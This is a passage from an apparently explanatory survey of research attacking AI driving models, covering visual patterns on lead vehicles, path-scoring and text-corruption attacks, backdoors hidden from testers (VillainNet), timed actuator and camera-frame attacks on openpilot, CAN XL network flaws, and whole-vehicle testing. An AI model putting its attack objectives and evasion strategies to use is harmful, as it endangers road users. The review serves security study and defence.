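Four studies from 2026 tested attacks on these types of models, but none attacked a production system. Sun and colleagues' attack, JackZebra, uses the display described earlier, on a vehicle ahead. Bouzidi and colleagues attacked the scoring of candidate paths, and *ReasonBreak* altered the text given to Alpamayo. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) made realistic-looking changes to camera images.

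| Study | Knowledge of the model | Closed-loop test | Real hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | White-box, with a smaller test using a surrogate | Yes | Small model car, indoors |
| Bouzidi and colleagues | White-box, with a smaller test using surrogates | No | None |
| *ReasonBreak* | Black-box | Yes, as well as tests on recorded scenes | None |
| Zeng and colleagues | White-box for the part that processes images | Yes, for one of two models | None |

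### JackZebra: leading a car along another route

Sun and colleagues designed an attack meant to let the victim drive normally but arrive somewhere else, whereas most published attacks try to cause a crash or push the car out of its lane. They prepared a set of patterns, each optimised to make the model steer by a particular amount. The vehicle ahead estimates how far the victim has strayed from the attacker's route and displays the pattern that should bring it back. The attack uses the same kind of feedback as a lane-centring controller, but acts on the victim's camera instead of its steering.

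The patterns had to work in changing surroundings, so the researchers optimised them against difficult conditions as well as typical ones. In simplified form, they looked for the pattern P that minimises

maximum over c of A(f(c, P)),

where c is a change to the background or the navigation signals, f is the driving model and A is the attack loss. This applies the worst-view idea described earlier to the whole scene.

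They tested the attack in CARLA on 13 routes, pairing each with three alternatives that passed through one, two and three junctions respectively. The victim was either SimLingo, a VLA model, or TCP, a smaller model that does not use language. Each model reached the attacker's destination on 34 of the 39 alternative routes, but on only 10 of the 13 with three junctions, where it had more chances to return to its own route. The researchers attribute most failures to simulator crashes, traffic lights and narrow roads.

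It is unclear how much of this success is due to the patterns, because a driving model may tend to follow the car ahead anyway. Sun and colleagues report no simulated run in which the lead vehicle took the alternative route with a blank screen. When the display changed, the victim's steering changed in the intended direction only about three quarters of the time.

The attack fell short in three of the 14 combinations of weather and light tested on one route. Heavy rain blurred the pattern in two of them, and in the third a low sun reflected off the back of the lead vehicle and shifted the pattern's colours. A filter that smooths suspicious parts of the image reduced the attack's success against TCP from 13 of 14 short routes to 9. In four of the five failures, however, the car had still completed at least 98% of the diverted route.

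The hardware test used a small model car as the victim, with TCP running on a separate server, and a phone as the attacker's screen. The car was instructed to drive straight ahead. In one of two indoor settings, a "left" pattern turned its steering 20.5° to the left on average and a "right" pattern turned it 13.1° to the right, compared with 1.4° without a pattern. The patterns therefore worked through a real screen and camera. But the attacker changed them in a fixed order, so the test did not show whether the feedback would work on a real vehicle.

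This attack mainly threatens passengers in driverless taxis, who may not know the way. The driver of an assisted car would probably notice a wrong turn, but a pattern that can steer the car is dangerous even if the driver quickly corrects the route.

### Off the Rails: tipping the choice between paths

The four planners that Bouzidi and colleagues attacked each choose from a fixed list of between 20 and 16,384 candidate paths. Some planners refine the candidates before scoring them. A neural network scores each path from the camera images, and the planner takes the highest-scoring one.

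Let s₁ be the score of the safe path the planner would normally choose and s₂ the score of a dangerous one. If an altered image can change any score by at most e, the planner can switch to the dangerous path only if

2e > s₁ − s₂,

because the attacker can lower one score and raise the other. With made-up scores of 0.62 and 0.60, moving each by slightly more than 0.01 is enough. A long list is likely to contain some dangerous paths that score almost as well as the best one. Bouzidi and colleagues treat the inequality as a guarantee that a large enough change will succeed, but it only rules out changes that are too small.

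Picking the highest-scoring path gives an attacker no gradient to follow, so during optimisation the researchers replaced this step with an average of all the candidate paths, weighted by score. They altered the front camera image to push this average path forwards, sideways or into sudden changes of speed.

The changes were barely visible, but they raised the share of scenes with an at-fault collision from between 1% and 11.3% to between 25.8% and 50.7%, depending on the planner. Three older attacks reached at most 31% under the same limit on the size of the changes. One of them was designed to disrupt the model's internal representation of the scene without aiming at any particular manoeuvre, and it had almost no effect on DiffusionDrive, the planner with the shortest list. Knowing how the planner turned scores into a path made the attack much more effective.

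Bouzidi and colleagues also report a 100% success rate on every planner, but they count any drop in the driving score as a success. By the same measure, patches with random patterns succeeded in 42% to 55% of cases.

Optimised patches were much less effective than changes to the whole image. The researchers digitally placed the patches on nearby vehicles and required each one to work in many scenes. DiffusionDrive's collision rate rose from 1.3% to 13.6%, but GTRS-Dense's rose only from 0.7% to 2.9%. GTRS-DP had the most collisions under whole-image changes, yet the patch raised its rate only from 9.3% to 10.7%. A planner's vulnerability to whole-image changes therefore does not reliably predict its vulnerability to a patch.

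Two of the planners, including GTRS-Dense, were also trained to predict collisions and departures from the road, and they used these predictions in scoring each path. GTRS-Dense resisted the digital attack best, but the other planner still had collisions in 45% of scenes. The predictions can't act as an independent check because they rely on the same altered image.

In the evaluation that Bouzidi and colleagues call closed-loop, the car's movement did not affect its camera images. The planner used recorded images to choose a path, and a simulator then moved the car along that path and checked for collisions. A real car would receive new images within a fraction of a second. It might then correct its course, or a continuing attack might push it further off course.

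### ReasonBreak: scrambled text

VLA models take text as input, which staged systems usually do not. *ReasonBreak* tested whether small corruptions of that text could mislead Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, which plan a path and write an explanation. The researchers changed capital letters, scrambled words and added wrong characters, but kept the meaning. They did not alter the camera images or use any information about the models' internals.

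In recorded scenes, the attack tried up to 100 corruptions and stopped when one worked. It changed how the model's explanation described the relation between the car and another object in 89% of cases for Alpamayo 1 and 63% for Alpamayo 1.5. The path was harder to change. Its error grew by more than a metre in 34% of scenes for Alpamayo 1 and 12% for Alpamayo 1.5.

The closed-loop test used 50 simulated clips and a weaker attacker, who corrupted the text at random each time the model ran instead of searching for the most effective version. Small errors still had time to build up, and the car strayed at least half a metre further than in an undisturbed run in 72% of clips with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with Alpamayo 1.5. Half a metre may be harmless on a wide road, but the car strayed more than three metres further in 32% of clips with Alpamayo 1 and 20% with Alpamayo 1.5. Successful attacks on Alpamayo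 1 added three or four collisions. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even without an attack, so its safety results are hard to interpret.

Malicious instructions in clean, correctly spelled text had little effect on either model. Alpamayo 1's average path error fell slightly, from 0.93 metres to between 0.84 and 0.88. The models' weakness seems to be sensitivity to unfamiliar-looking text more than a tendency to follow malicious instructions.

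Changes in the model's written explanation were only weakly related to changes in its path. A monitor that read only the explanations would miss some dangerous paths, because the path could change while the explanation stayed much the same. It would also raise alarms about safe paths when only the explanation changed.

An attacker's main difficulty may be getting access to the text. The main tests corrupted the model's general instructions, which a manufacturer would probably build into the software. The researchers suggest speech recognition could introduce similar errors, but did not test audio. Navigation commands are a more plausible target, and corrupting them changed Alpamayo 1.5's path about as often as corrupting the general instructions did. A simple program that standardised the text and corrected misspellings removed some of the weakness, cutting the success rate for changing the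 explanation as a whole from 84% to 43%.

### Adversarial Flow Matching: changes that look natural

Ordinary adversarial changes can leave visible noise in an image. Zeng and colleagues hid their changes using an image generator trained by flow matching. This method trains a generator to turn random noise into an image along a nearly straight path, so it can produce the image in a single step. The researchers converted each camera image into the generator's internal form, made small changes there, and turned the result back into an image. They chose the changes that most disturbed how the driving model represented the road and the areas it relied on most.

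The paper calls the attack grey-box because it does not use the part of the model that plans the path. But the attack needs gradients from the part that processes the image, so in practice the attacker must have that part's weights. The paper's suggestion that an attacker need only know the general type of network applies to the transfer tests, where the results were much weaker.

On recorded images, the attack made SimLingo plan an unsafe path in about 87% of daytime and 86% of night-time cases. In closed-loop tests on ten CARLA routes, the researchers altered only one frame in ten. SimLingo completed every route without the attack. Under attack, it completed an average of 17% of each route, averaged 1.5 collisions per route, and stayed stationary for too long on six of the ten routes.

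Some other attacks would look stronger if judged by route completion alone. One that shifted the image's colours reduced completion to zero, but only because the car never moved, so it caused no collisions. This distinction matters for driver assistance because a driver can easily deal with a car that does not set off but may not have time to correct one that leaves the road.

The attack is also slow. Each altered image took about 6.7 seconds to make on a powerful graphics card. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels 93 metres. A simulation can be paused until the image is ready, but on a real road the image would arrive too late. The attacker would also need access to the camera feed inside the vehicle. Zeng and colleagues suggest printing patterns prepared in advance, but they tested only digital images.

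Images made for SimLingo misled TransFuser, the second model, in only 12.8% of cases. Images made for TransFuser misled SimLingo in 46.7% of cases, but this may be weak evidence of the attack's effectiveness. The colour-shifting method succeeded against SimLingo in 45% of cases with images made for TransFuser, compared with 25% to 32% with images made for SimLingo itself. Something other than the attack, perhaps unfamiliar scenes from TransFuser's dataset, probably contributed to SimLingo's failures.

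### Are end-to-end models easier to attack?

None of the four studies ran the same attack on a staged system and an end-to-end one. Zeng and colleagues compare SimLingo with TransFuser, which they call modular, but TransFuser is also trained end to end. Success rates from separate studies can't be reliably compared, since one may count a half-metre deviation as a success and another a collision.

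An attacker who has the weights can probably optimise an attack more easily on an end-to-end model than on a staged system, and brief errors may do more harm. Disturbing one frame in ten was enough to make SimLingo fail, whereas a tracker in a staged system would often smooth over such brief errors. But trackers don't reliably protect staged systems, since Jia and colleagues needed only two or three consecutive frames to hijack one.

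End-to-end models also lack some weaknesses of staged ones, such as the fixed safety margins that PlanFuzz exposed. Bouzidi and colleagues found that attacks transfer poorly between architectures, which hinders an attacker without the model's weights.

That obstacle may be smaller for models built on similar vision-language components. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested patches on simulated bus shelters and billboards. Three driving models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5% to 76% of frames with a patch, compared with 4% to 6% without one. The researchers did not use the models' weights, but they needed about 6,000 queries for each patch, which would be difficult with a model inside a car. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*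 (2026), by the same group, found that patches kept 73% to 91% of their effectiveness when moved from one model to another. The group attributes this partly to related image encoders, which convert pictures into features. Large visible patches may also transfer better than the faint pixel changes Bouzidi and colleagues used. If manufacturers build on the same few public encoders, an attacker could learn a lot about a secret model by studying a public one.

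An end-to-end model still leaves one place for a check, between the chosen path and the controls. Bouzidi and colleagues recommend a rule-based test there that can reject a path leading off the road or into an obstacle. To be independent, the test would need road and obstacle data from a source other than the model, such as radar or a separate detector, which brings back part of the staged design.

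## Attacks from inside the training process, software and vehicle network

A safety check between a driving model and the controls helps only if an attacker cannot reach the software around it. Attacking the training process, the car's software or its network requires far more access than attacking with a printed pattern. Attackers with that access can use design information to work out where a change will go unnoticed and when it will do harm.

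### Backdoors and their triggers

*BadNets* (2017) was an early demonstration of backdoors. Researchers added a small image, such as a yellow square, to some of the traffic signs in a model's training data and gave those signs false labels. In one version, the trained model classified a stop sign with the square as a speed-limit sign. In another, which used random false labels, it misread more than 98% of the signs with the square.

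The trigger can also be rainy weather or a particular arrangement of traffic, rather than something added to a sign. *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes a backdoor that makes a model read red lights as green when it rains. In *Physical Backdoor Trigger Activation of Autonomous Vehicle using Reachability Analysis*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) calculated how to bring about a traffic arrangement that sets off a backdoor without breaking the rules of the road, and achieved it nearly every time in tests on typical traffic scenarios.

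A developer can test a finished model for backdoors before using it. *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack designed to evade those tests by hiding the backdoor in a SuperNet, a large model that contains up to 10¹⁹ smaller ones. These subnetworks share one set of weights, and the device switches between them as its need for speed or accuracy changes. In the paper's example, a car driving slowly in a storm reads signs with a large, accurate subnetwork, then switches to a smaller, faster one in sunshine. The attacker wants the trigger to work only in the storm.

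Shared weights make this difficult. When the researchers trained a SuperNet on poisoned images in the usual way, virtually every subnetwork responded to the trigger, so a tester could have found the backdoor in any of them. VillainNet trains the target subnetwork and the others towards opposite goals. In simplified form, it minimises

average over s of [D(s, target) × E(s, correct label) + p × E(target, attacker's label)],

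where s is another subnetwork, E is the error a subnetwork makes in giving that label to images with the trigger, D is the distance between the two subnetworks, and p sets the balance. The correct label counts most for distant subnetworks, so they learn to ignore the trigger.

The researchers tried several ways of measuring D, and the choice involves a trade-off. If only one subnetwork contains the backdoor, the car may never select that subnetwork. If D measures the difference in how much computation the subnetworks need, the backdoor spreads to others of similar size. The car might also use these in a storm, but a tester is then more likely to come across the backdoor.

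In tests on German traffic signs with a coloured square as the trigger, the backdoor worked on 75% to 99.6% of triggered images in the target subnetwork, depending on the SuperNet and the target. It worked on at most 17% in the other subnetworks used for comparison. Accuracy on ordinary signs stayed at about 94% to 96%.

To estimate how hard the backdoor is to find, Oygenblik and colleagues sampled 1,000 subnetworks after each attack. Ordinary poisoning was detectable in all of them, but VillainNet was detectable in only 4 to 67, depending on the version. They calculate that a tester would have to try 66 subnetworks on average and 250 in the hardest case. Fewer than 30 would be enough for half of the 12 versions, but a few hard cases raise the average.

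The calculation assumes that testers pick subnetworks at random. A carmaker knows which ones its cars select and could test those first, which would remove much of the attacker's advantage. However, the researchers measured each subnetwork's response using the trigger itself, which a real tester would not have.

The attacker needs to know the SuperNet's architecture and the rules the car uses to choose a subnetwork. They also need access to the training process, for instance as an employee or by tampering with a publicly shared model. The researchers acknowledge that linking a subnetwork to a driving condition takes close familiarity with the system. They tested only image classifiers, so their results are evidence about hiding a backdoor but provide little evidence about what a car would do once someone triggered it.

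### Hazard analysis as a guide to timing

An attacker with access to a moving car's software has to decide when to act, because a sudden acceleration on an empty road may only alert the driver.

Safety engineers already use hazard analysis to work out which commands are dangerous and when. They start from an accident, such as hitting the vehicle ahead, and work back to the state that leads to it, such as following too closely. They then identify the situations in which each command the system can give would produce that state. Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, did this for cruise control and lane centring.

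| Situation | Dangerous command | Possible accident |
|---|---|---|
| Close behind a slower vehicle | Accelerate | Collision with the vehicle ahead |
| Travelling fast, with nothing close ahead and no gap closing | Brake | Collision from behind |
| Travelling fast, close to the edge of the lane | Steer towards that edge | Collision with a roadside object or a vehicle in the next lane |

"Close" here refers to the headway time,

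headway time = distance to the vehicle ahead / own speed.

A car travelling at 108 km/h, 45 metres behind a van, has a headway of 1.5 seconds. If it is also going faster than the van, it is in the first situation.

Anyone can draw up this table without secret information, because it follows from the purpose of any cruise control or lane-centring system. The attacker then needs details of the particular product to find out how large a change its safety checks will allow.

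### Corrupted commands to the actuators

The 2022 study applied the table to openpilot in the CARLA simulator. The researchers assumed an attacker who could read the messages between the system's components and change the throttle, brake and steering commands on their way to the car, for example through a malicious software update. When the car was in one of the listed situations, their program substituted the dangerous command. It kept every command within openpilot's safety limits, which are public.

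The simulated car approached a slower vehicle at about 97 km/h. Of 1,440 runs, 83.4% became hazardous and 44.5% ended in an accident. In three comparison attacks with random timing, 26.9% to 53.5% of runs became hazardous. All but four of the 1,201 hazards in the main attack arose without an alert from the system.

Most of this advantage seems to have come from continuing the attack for as long as the situation remained dangerous, not from the start time alone. When the researchers chose the start from the table but stopped after a random time, 26.9% of runs became hazardous, fewer than the 39.8% when both the start and the duration were random. When they based both on the situation, without yet adjusting the size of the commands, the figure rose to 76.6%.

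A simulated driver, who reacted 2.5 seconds after an alert or an obvious anomaly, prevented only one hazard, because the attack stayed below the limits that would have made this driver react. A real driver might also notice a shrinking gap or an approaching guardrail, but would have little time to do so when the attack changed the steering, since those hazards developed in less than 1.5 seconds on average. The simulation also left out emergency braking and any checks in the car's own electronics.

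### Altered camera frames

In a later study by the same group, *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2025), Zhou, Chen and colleagues altered openpilot's camera input rather than its commands. Their program changed the frames before they reached the AI model so that the vehicle ahead seemed farther away, and cruise control then accelerated towards it. The researchers assumed that attackers could change live camera frames and had full knowledge of the system's design, which they could gain from public source code or by taking apart a similar car. In their experiments, the researchers used a malicious software update to change the frames.

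A pattern prepared in advance would not fit, because the vehicle ahead changes size and position in the picture. The program therefore had to improve its pattern during the drive, with only 50 milliseconds between frames. It saved time by starting from the previous frame's pattern, moved and resized to follow the vehicle. In simplified form, it minimised

−(growth in the predicted distance) + a × (size of the change to the image),

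where a sets how much the attacker values an inconspicuous pattern. The program also kept the change within the noise that openpilot's Kalman filter expects. In the researchers' tests, combining the camera with radar did not prevent collisions. FusionRipper exploited a similar tolerance for noise in a vehicle's positioning software.

Each version of the attack had 1,000 simulated runs. The table shows how many ended in a collision.

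| Attack | No safety features | Driver and command limits; emergency braking off or using the altered camera | Driver and command limits; emergency braking with its own camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen timing, new method | 100% | 82.6% | 48.7% |
| Chosen timing, older optimisation method | 53.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Chosen timing, random pixels | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Random timing, new method | 3.5% | Not tested | Not tested |

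The attack caused 28.6 times as many hazards with chosen timing as with random timing, but only when no safety features were active. In the 2022 study, the attack with chosen timing caused only about twice as many hazards as the fully random one. The ratio was probably smaller because the 2022 attack could also steer, and wrong steering is dangerous on almost any road, while unwanted acceleration does harm only when there is something to hit.

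The 82.6% figure applies only when emergency braking is switched off or relies on the same altered images. Some cars lose their emergency braking when the owner installs openpilot. When emergency braking had a separate camera, it activated in every run, but in almost half of them the car's gradual approach had left too little room to stop.

The simulated driver again made the attack easier. It noticed warnings and unexpected acceleration at once but took 2.5 seconds to act, and it considered the gap too small only when it had shrunk to about a car's length. Many attentive drivers would brake before that. The researchers also made the attack harder by assuming that the driver would watch the camera picture on openpilot's screen for signs of tampering. Thirty people who looked at such pictures could hardly see the changes.

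Zhou and colleagues also tested the attack on a 2020 Lexus fitted with openpilot. On the road, the altered frames increased the estimated distance to a real vehicle by 15.3 metres on average, but only in a second copy of the model that did not control the car. In a full test, the Lexus approached a mock car made of plastic pipe and a photograph of a car's rear. It followed at a safe distance without the attack, but hit the mock car when attacked, even though emergency braking had activated. The warning came only 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before impact. Plastic pipe probably reflects radar much less than a real car does, so this test, like the earlier one with cardboard boxes, may understate how well emergency braking works.

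### Seven flaws in the next vehicle network

An attacker who controls one computer in a car may still need to reach the others. Most of a car's computers communicate over a controller area network, or CAN. The latest version, CAN XL, carries larger messages at higher speed and should become the main network for driver assistance in future cars. In September 2026, Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* reported seven previously unknown flaws in the CAN XL standards. CAN XL's core rules for sending messages and handling errors also retain every known weakness of the older versions.

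An attacker who controls one computer on the network could intercept and replace messages, take another computer offline, or send different information to different systems. The researchers confirmed the flaws in commercial hardware and demonstrated attacks on a test bench that mimics a vehicle network. Several of the attacks were faster and harder to detect than similar ones on the original CAN.

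Some of these findings conflict with what engineers expect of the network. *11 reason to use CAN XL* (Lennartsson, 2026), a set of slides from the network-equipment maker Kvaser, lists among the network's advantages that identical data reaches every computer at the same instant and that messages which break the rules are easy to detect. When an attacker is on the network, it is no longer safe to assume that every computer receives the same data at once, and detecting rule-breaking messages offers little protection if the rules permit the attack.

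In driver assistance, the flaws could let a compromised computer that has no role in driving do what the 2022 study assumed an attacker could do. An attacker might also send different values to cruise control and emergency braking, so that the two no longer check each other. These are inferences from the published description, and Georgia Tech does not report an attack on a driver-assistance system in a car.

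Secrecy cannot help here, because every manufacturer of compatible equipment needs the standard. Few production vehicles use CAN XL yet, so the standard can still be changed. The researchers have proposed new rules that would prevent several of the attacks, and they also recommend message authentication, which is covered later. One equipment maker has fixed its product.

### Why not simply take over the controls?

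Someone who can alter camera frames inside a car may be able to do harm more directly, such as by ordering the car to accelerate. The 2025 study tested this more direct approach using the command attack from 2022, limited to acceleration. Without emergency braking, the command attack succeeded in 81.9% of runs, about as often as the camera attack. With emergency braking on, its success rate fell to 20.3%, because the braking system still perceived the road correctly and intervened.

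The camera attack's 82.6% success rate is not a fair comparison because the attack also misled emergency braking in that test. For a closer comparison, the researchers replayed the exact commands that the camera attack had produced, without altering the images. This succeeded in 34.5% of runs, compared with 48.7% for the camera attack when emergency braking had its own camera. Subtlety helped, but much of the benefit came from deceiving two systems through one shared camera.

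The objection is stronger for steering. In the 2022 simulations, commands to steer right stayed within openpilot's limits and led to a collision in every run, and emergency braking isn't designed to keep a car in its lane. An attacker with enough control could also switch off the safety checks, or perhaps use a flaw like those in CAN XL to take the emergency-braking computer offline. Altering camera frames makes most sense for someone who can reach the camera data but not the commands, or who wants the crash to look like an accident.

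For a backdoor, subtlety is essential, because a model that misread every stop sign would fail its first test.

All these attacks still require access to the target system, and extracting the software from one's own car doesn't give access to anyone else's. But according to the abstract of Weimerskirch's talk in the USENIX programme, AI may reduce the skill and money an attack requires and attract attackers to targets that were not worth the effort before.

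## Testing whether a fooled model makes the car misbehave

Zhou and colleagues judged their attacks on openpilot by how often the car crashed. Junjie Shen, Ningfei Wang and colleagues surveyed research up to 2021 and found that only 16 of 63 attacks and defences came with a test like this, of how the whole vehicle behaved. The share was 7.4% for attacks on camera object detection, the most popular target, and 100% for attack papers on drones.

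Much of this is due to cost. A research vehicle with a full self-driving system costs about $250,000, and few universities have a track where they could let it crash. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), a study of pedestrians whose patterned T-shirts together deceive a car, used only a simulator, citing both the cost of a physical test and the potential danger to the pedestrians.

### Four kinds of test

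| Test | How it works | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images alone | Researchers run the model on recorded images, with and without the attack | How often the model is wrong, over thousands of images | Tracking, planning, control, and the effect of the car's own movement |
| Closed-loop simulation | A simulator draws each new frame from wherever the last command took the car | Whether errors die out or build up into a crash | Real light, lenses, print and road surfaces, and usually the software of cars on sale |
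| Hardware on a bench | A simulator or recording feeds sensor data to a real driving computer | Whether everything still works at the speed of the real hardware | The road, and usually the sensors |
| Track test with a production car | Researchers drive a car on sale past the real pattern | Whether the finished product misbehaves | The reason for the result, high speeds, and large numbers of runs |

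Bench tests are the least familiar of these and seem to be the least common. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of work on the differences between simulated and real tests, counts 25 studies with driving computers or similar processors, compared with 76 with full-size vehicles and 91 with no hardware or none specified. The bench test in *FaultGene* (2026) connects a simulator by cable to a small Nvidia computer, which receives images from up to six cameras ten times a second and returns 100 control commands a second.

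Results from one kind of test do not reliably predict results from another. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) applied 72 disturbances, such as blur, rain and missing lidar points, to recorded data, then on a bench, and finally to the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat driving itself along a city street at 20 km/h. The bench replayed recordings, so it tested computing speed rather than driving. Bench testing ruled out several disturbances that took too long to compute, including a simulated snowfall that took about 35 seconds per lidar scan.

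The distortions ranked differently on the road than in the recordings. Simulated raindrops caused eight times as much average steering error in the recordings as pixelation did, yet the car completed the route with the strongest raindrops and oversteered off course with the strongest pixelation. The mismatch was even clearer in the lidar system, which used different software. Randomly thinning the lidar points left it with 74% of its usual detections, and the car still finished. With a type of random noise that left 96% of detections intact, the car failed at every strength tested. Lambertenghi and colleagues saw parked vehicles disappear from the detections and reappear from one frame to the next, a flicker that is hidden by averaging over frames and that probably kept the planner from settling on a path.

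None of these disturbances was an attack, and the camera model was small and only controlled steering. But the mismatch went both ways, so an attack that looks weak on recorded images could still be dangerous on the road.

### PASS and the six gaps

Junjie Shen and colleagues identified six research gaps from their survey and considered the lack of whole-vehicle tests the most critical. They also found a lack of attacks on prediction and planning, far more attacks than defences (about 86% to 14%), and few attacks through software, networks or training (11%). Almost all the attacks were meant to make the car drive wrongly, and hardly any were meant to steal private data or make a component unavailable. Of 34 papers at security conferences, at most seven came with published code, which makes it hard for others to repeat the work.

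These figures describe research up to 2021. PlanFuzz and the study of CAN XL have since started to fill two of the gaps.

To make whole-vehicle tests cheaper, the group built PASS, the Platform for Autonomous driving Safety and Security. Its software bridge carries sensor data from a road simulator to a driving system and sends the system's commands back. Researchers add their attack or defence as a plug-in and choose a driving scenario. PASS then calculates standard measures, such as the collision rate or how far the car ran past a stop line. Researchers can compare two attacks directly because they can test both with the same scenarios and measures.

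The group used PASS to test three published attacks that alter a stop sign so that a detector misses it, under 45 combinations of speed, light and weather. Frame by frame, the attacks worked about as well as originally reported, and ShapeShifter hid the sign in over 90% of frames within ten metres. But the other two, RP2 and SIB, never made the car run the stop sign, and ShapeShifter did so only at 10 mph (16 km/h), the lowest speed. They mostly failed because the car had detected the sign from farther away, where the attacks were weaker, and its tracker retained the sign after the detector lost it. At 10 mph, the car spent long enough near the sign for the tracker to drop it.

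*PASS* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar outcome from a contest run on the platform of the same name. Teams designed a patch for the side of a truck and scored only if the simulated car crashed into the truck. One patch fooled the detector more than 60% of the time but didn't cause a crash, because of the tracker. A few entries did cause a crash by hiding the truck over many consecutive frames.

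The simulator's developers compared detection of a ShapeShifter sign in the simulator with detection on 20 real drives and found an average correlation of 0.75, which they call sufficient. The correlation is strong, but it accounts for only a little over half of the variation. The comparison also covered only one attack, and it measured detection rather than the car's behaviour. *MetAdv* (2025), a newer platform with 23 digital and ten physical attacks built in, can connect the same tests to bench hardware and real vehicles.

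### Hidden signs and four production cars

The best test of finished products so far concerns traffic signs. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which was presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They name five candidates (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they tested.

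The researchers chose the three sign-hiding attacks that had already worked on unfamiliar models in physical tests: RP2, SIB and FTE. None had published code, so they rebuilt the attacks from the papers, with advice from the inventors. They prepared each attack on two surrogate models and put the stickers on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. One car could read only stop signs, two could read only speed limits, and one could read both. This made five pairs of car and sign, or 30 combinations across the three attacks and two surrogates.

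The researchers ran the tests on the roof of a car park on a sunny afternoon. For each combination, they drove past the sign three times at 5 mph (8 km/h), starting about 50 metres away. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which is before reaching a stop sign or when passing a speed limit sign.

With unaltered signs, the cars were right every time. With the stickers, the attacks failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded in all three for the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for attacks on unfamiliar models.

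Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, one with RP2 and one with SIB. A third of the combinations for that function worked every time, which is a serious weakness in that one car. The same car read every altered speed-limit sign correctly. FTE failed on all four cars, although its inventors had reported success against an unnamed production car.

The comparison needs some caution because earlier papers generally counted frames in which the detector missed the sign, while the new test counted whole drives. Three identical results are also weak evidence of what would happen in thirty runs. Wang and colleagues explain that more runs would have taken all day, and the light would have changed during them. Their estimate that the results represent at least 33.2% of sign-reading cars sold in the US in 2023 seems too high, because it counts every car sold by five brands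 when they tested only one model from each of four brands.

### Signs that a car remembers

The researchers suspected that something after the detector was defeating the attacks. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a real sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, then drove past the empty spot.

Three of the four cars behaved in every run as if the sign were still there. A tracker typically keeps a missing object for three seconds at most, but these cars kept the sign in memory for a minute and dropped it only after passing its position. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation. It makes sense for driving, since a stop sign still applies when a lorry blocks it from view.

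For an attacker, the effect depends on the goal. Suppose the car has m separate moments at which it could detect and store a sign. An attack that hides a real sign has to succeed at all of them, because one correct detection is enough for the car to remember. An attack that creates a false sign has to succeed only once. If the moments are independent, and the attack works with probability h or a at each one, then

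chance that the real sign stays hidden = hᵐ

chance that a false sign appears = 1 − (1 − a)ᵐ.

Over ten moments, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each moment hides it throughout in only about 35% of drives (0.9¹⁰). A false sign that works 10% of the time at each moment works at least once in about 65% of drives (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

Real moments are not independent, since neighbouring frames look alike. If all ten always came out the same way, the chances would return to 90% and 10%. The chances for a given car lie somewhere between those figures and the ones for independent moments, but memory still makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier.

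The number of moments depends on speed:

m = d / (v × t),

where d is the distance over which the car can read the sign, v is its speed, and t is the shortest time it needs to store a detection. Wang and colleagues found that one second was enough, so t is at most that. If d is 30 metres and t is one second, a car has about 13 moments at 5 mph but only about two at 30 mph. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each moment would then succeed in 24% of drives at the lower speed and 79% at the higher one. Testing at walking pace therefore probably made the attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic. In the PASS tests, low speed had the opposite effect and helped the attacker, because that system's tracker forgets after a set time and not at a set place.

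Wang and colleagues turned the formulas into measures that others can calculate without a car. The measures use a separate success rate for each stretch of the approach and average over ordinary speeds of 25 to 35 mph. Even with full access to the model, some attacks score far lower on these measures than on individual frames. RP2 hid a stop sign in 57% of frames on average but in only 10% between five and ten metres away, and its calculated success rate for a whole approach is 6.6%.

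The table compares attacks prepared on one model and used on others. The two middle columns cover stop signs and six publicly available models.

| Attack | Success on other models, original papers | Frames with the sign hidden, new tests | Calculated success with memory | Combinations that worked on production cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 42.6% | 14.5% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% | 1 of 10 |
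| FTE | 89.8% | 35.7% | 11.0% | 0 of 10 |
| Average or total | 51.6% | 39.1% | 12.6% | 2 of 30 |

Part of the fall from 51.6% has nothing to do with cars. When the researchers repeated the frame-by-frame tests, FTE did far worse than its paper had reported, even though their version matched the original's results on the model FTE was built for.

Wang and colleagues think memory may be a major factor because the calculated 12.6% is similar to the measured 6.67%. The results for individual cars fit this explanation less well. The only car without spatial memory resisted all six attacks on its stop sign, so something else protected it, and the attacks fooled one car that has spatial memory. Differences between the surrogates and the cars' own models probably explain a good deal of the result, but nobody outside the manufacturers can check this.

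### False signs

If memory makes false signs more effective, attacks that create them should work better on production cars. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested posters that look to people like street art or advertisements. They drove cars from two leading brands past posters meant to make the car detect a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign, ten times in each arrangement. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% thought such an image contained a real sign.

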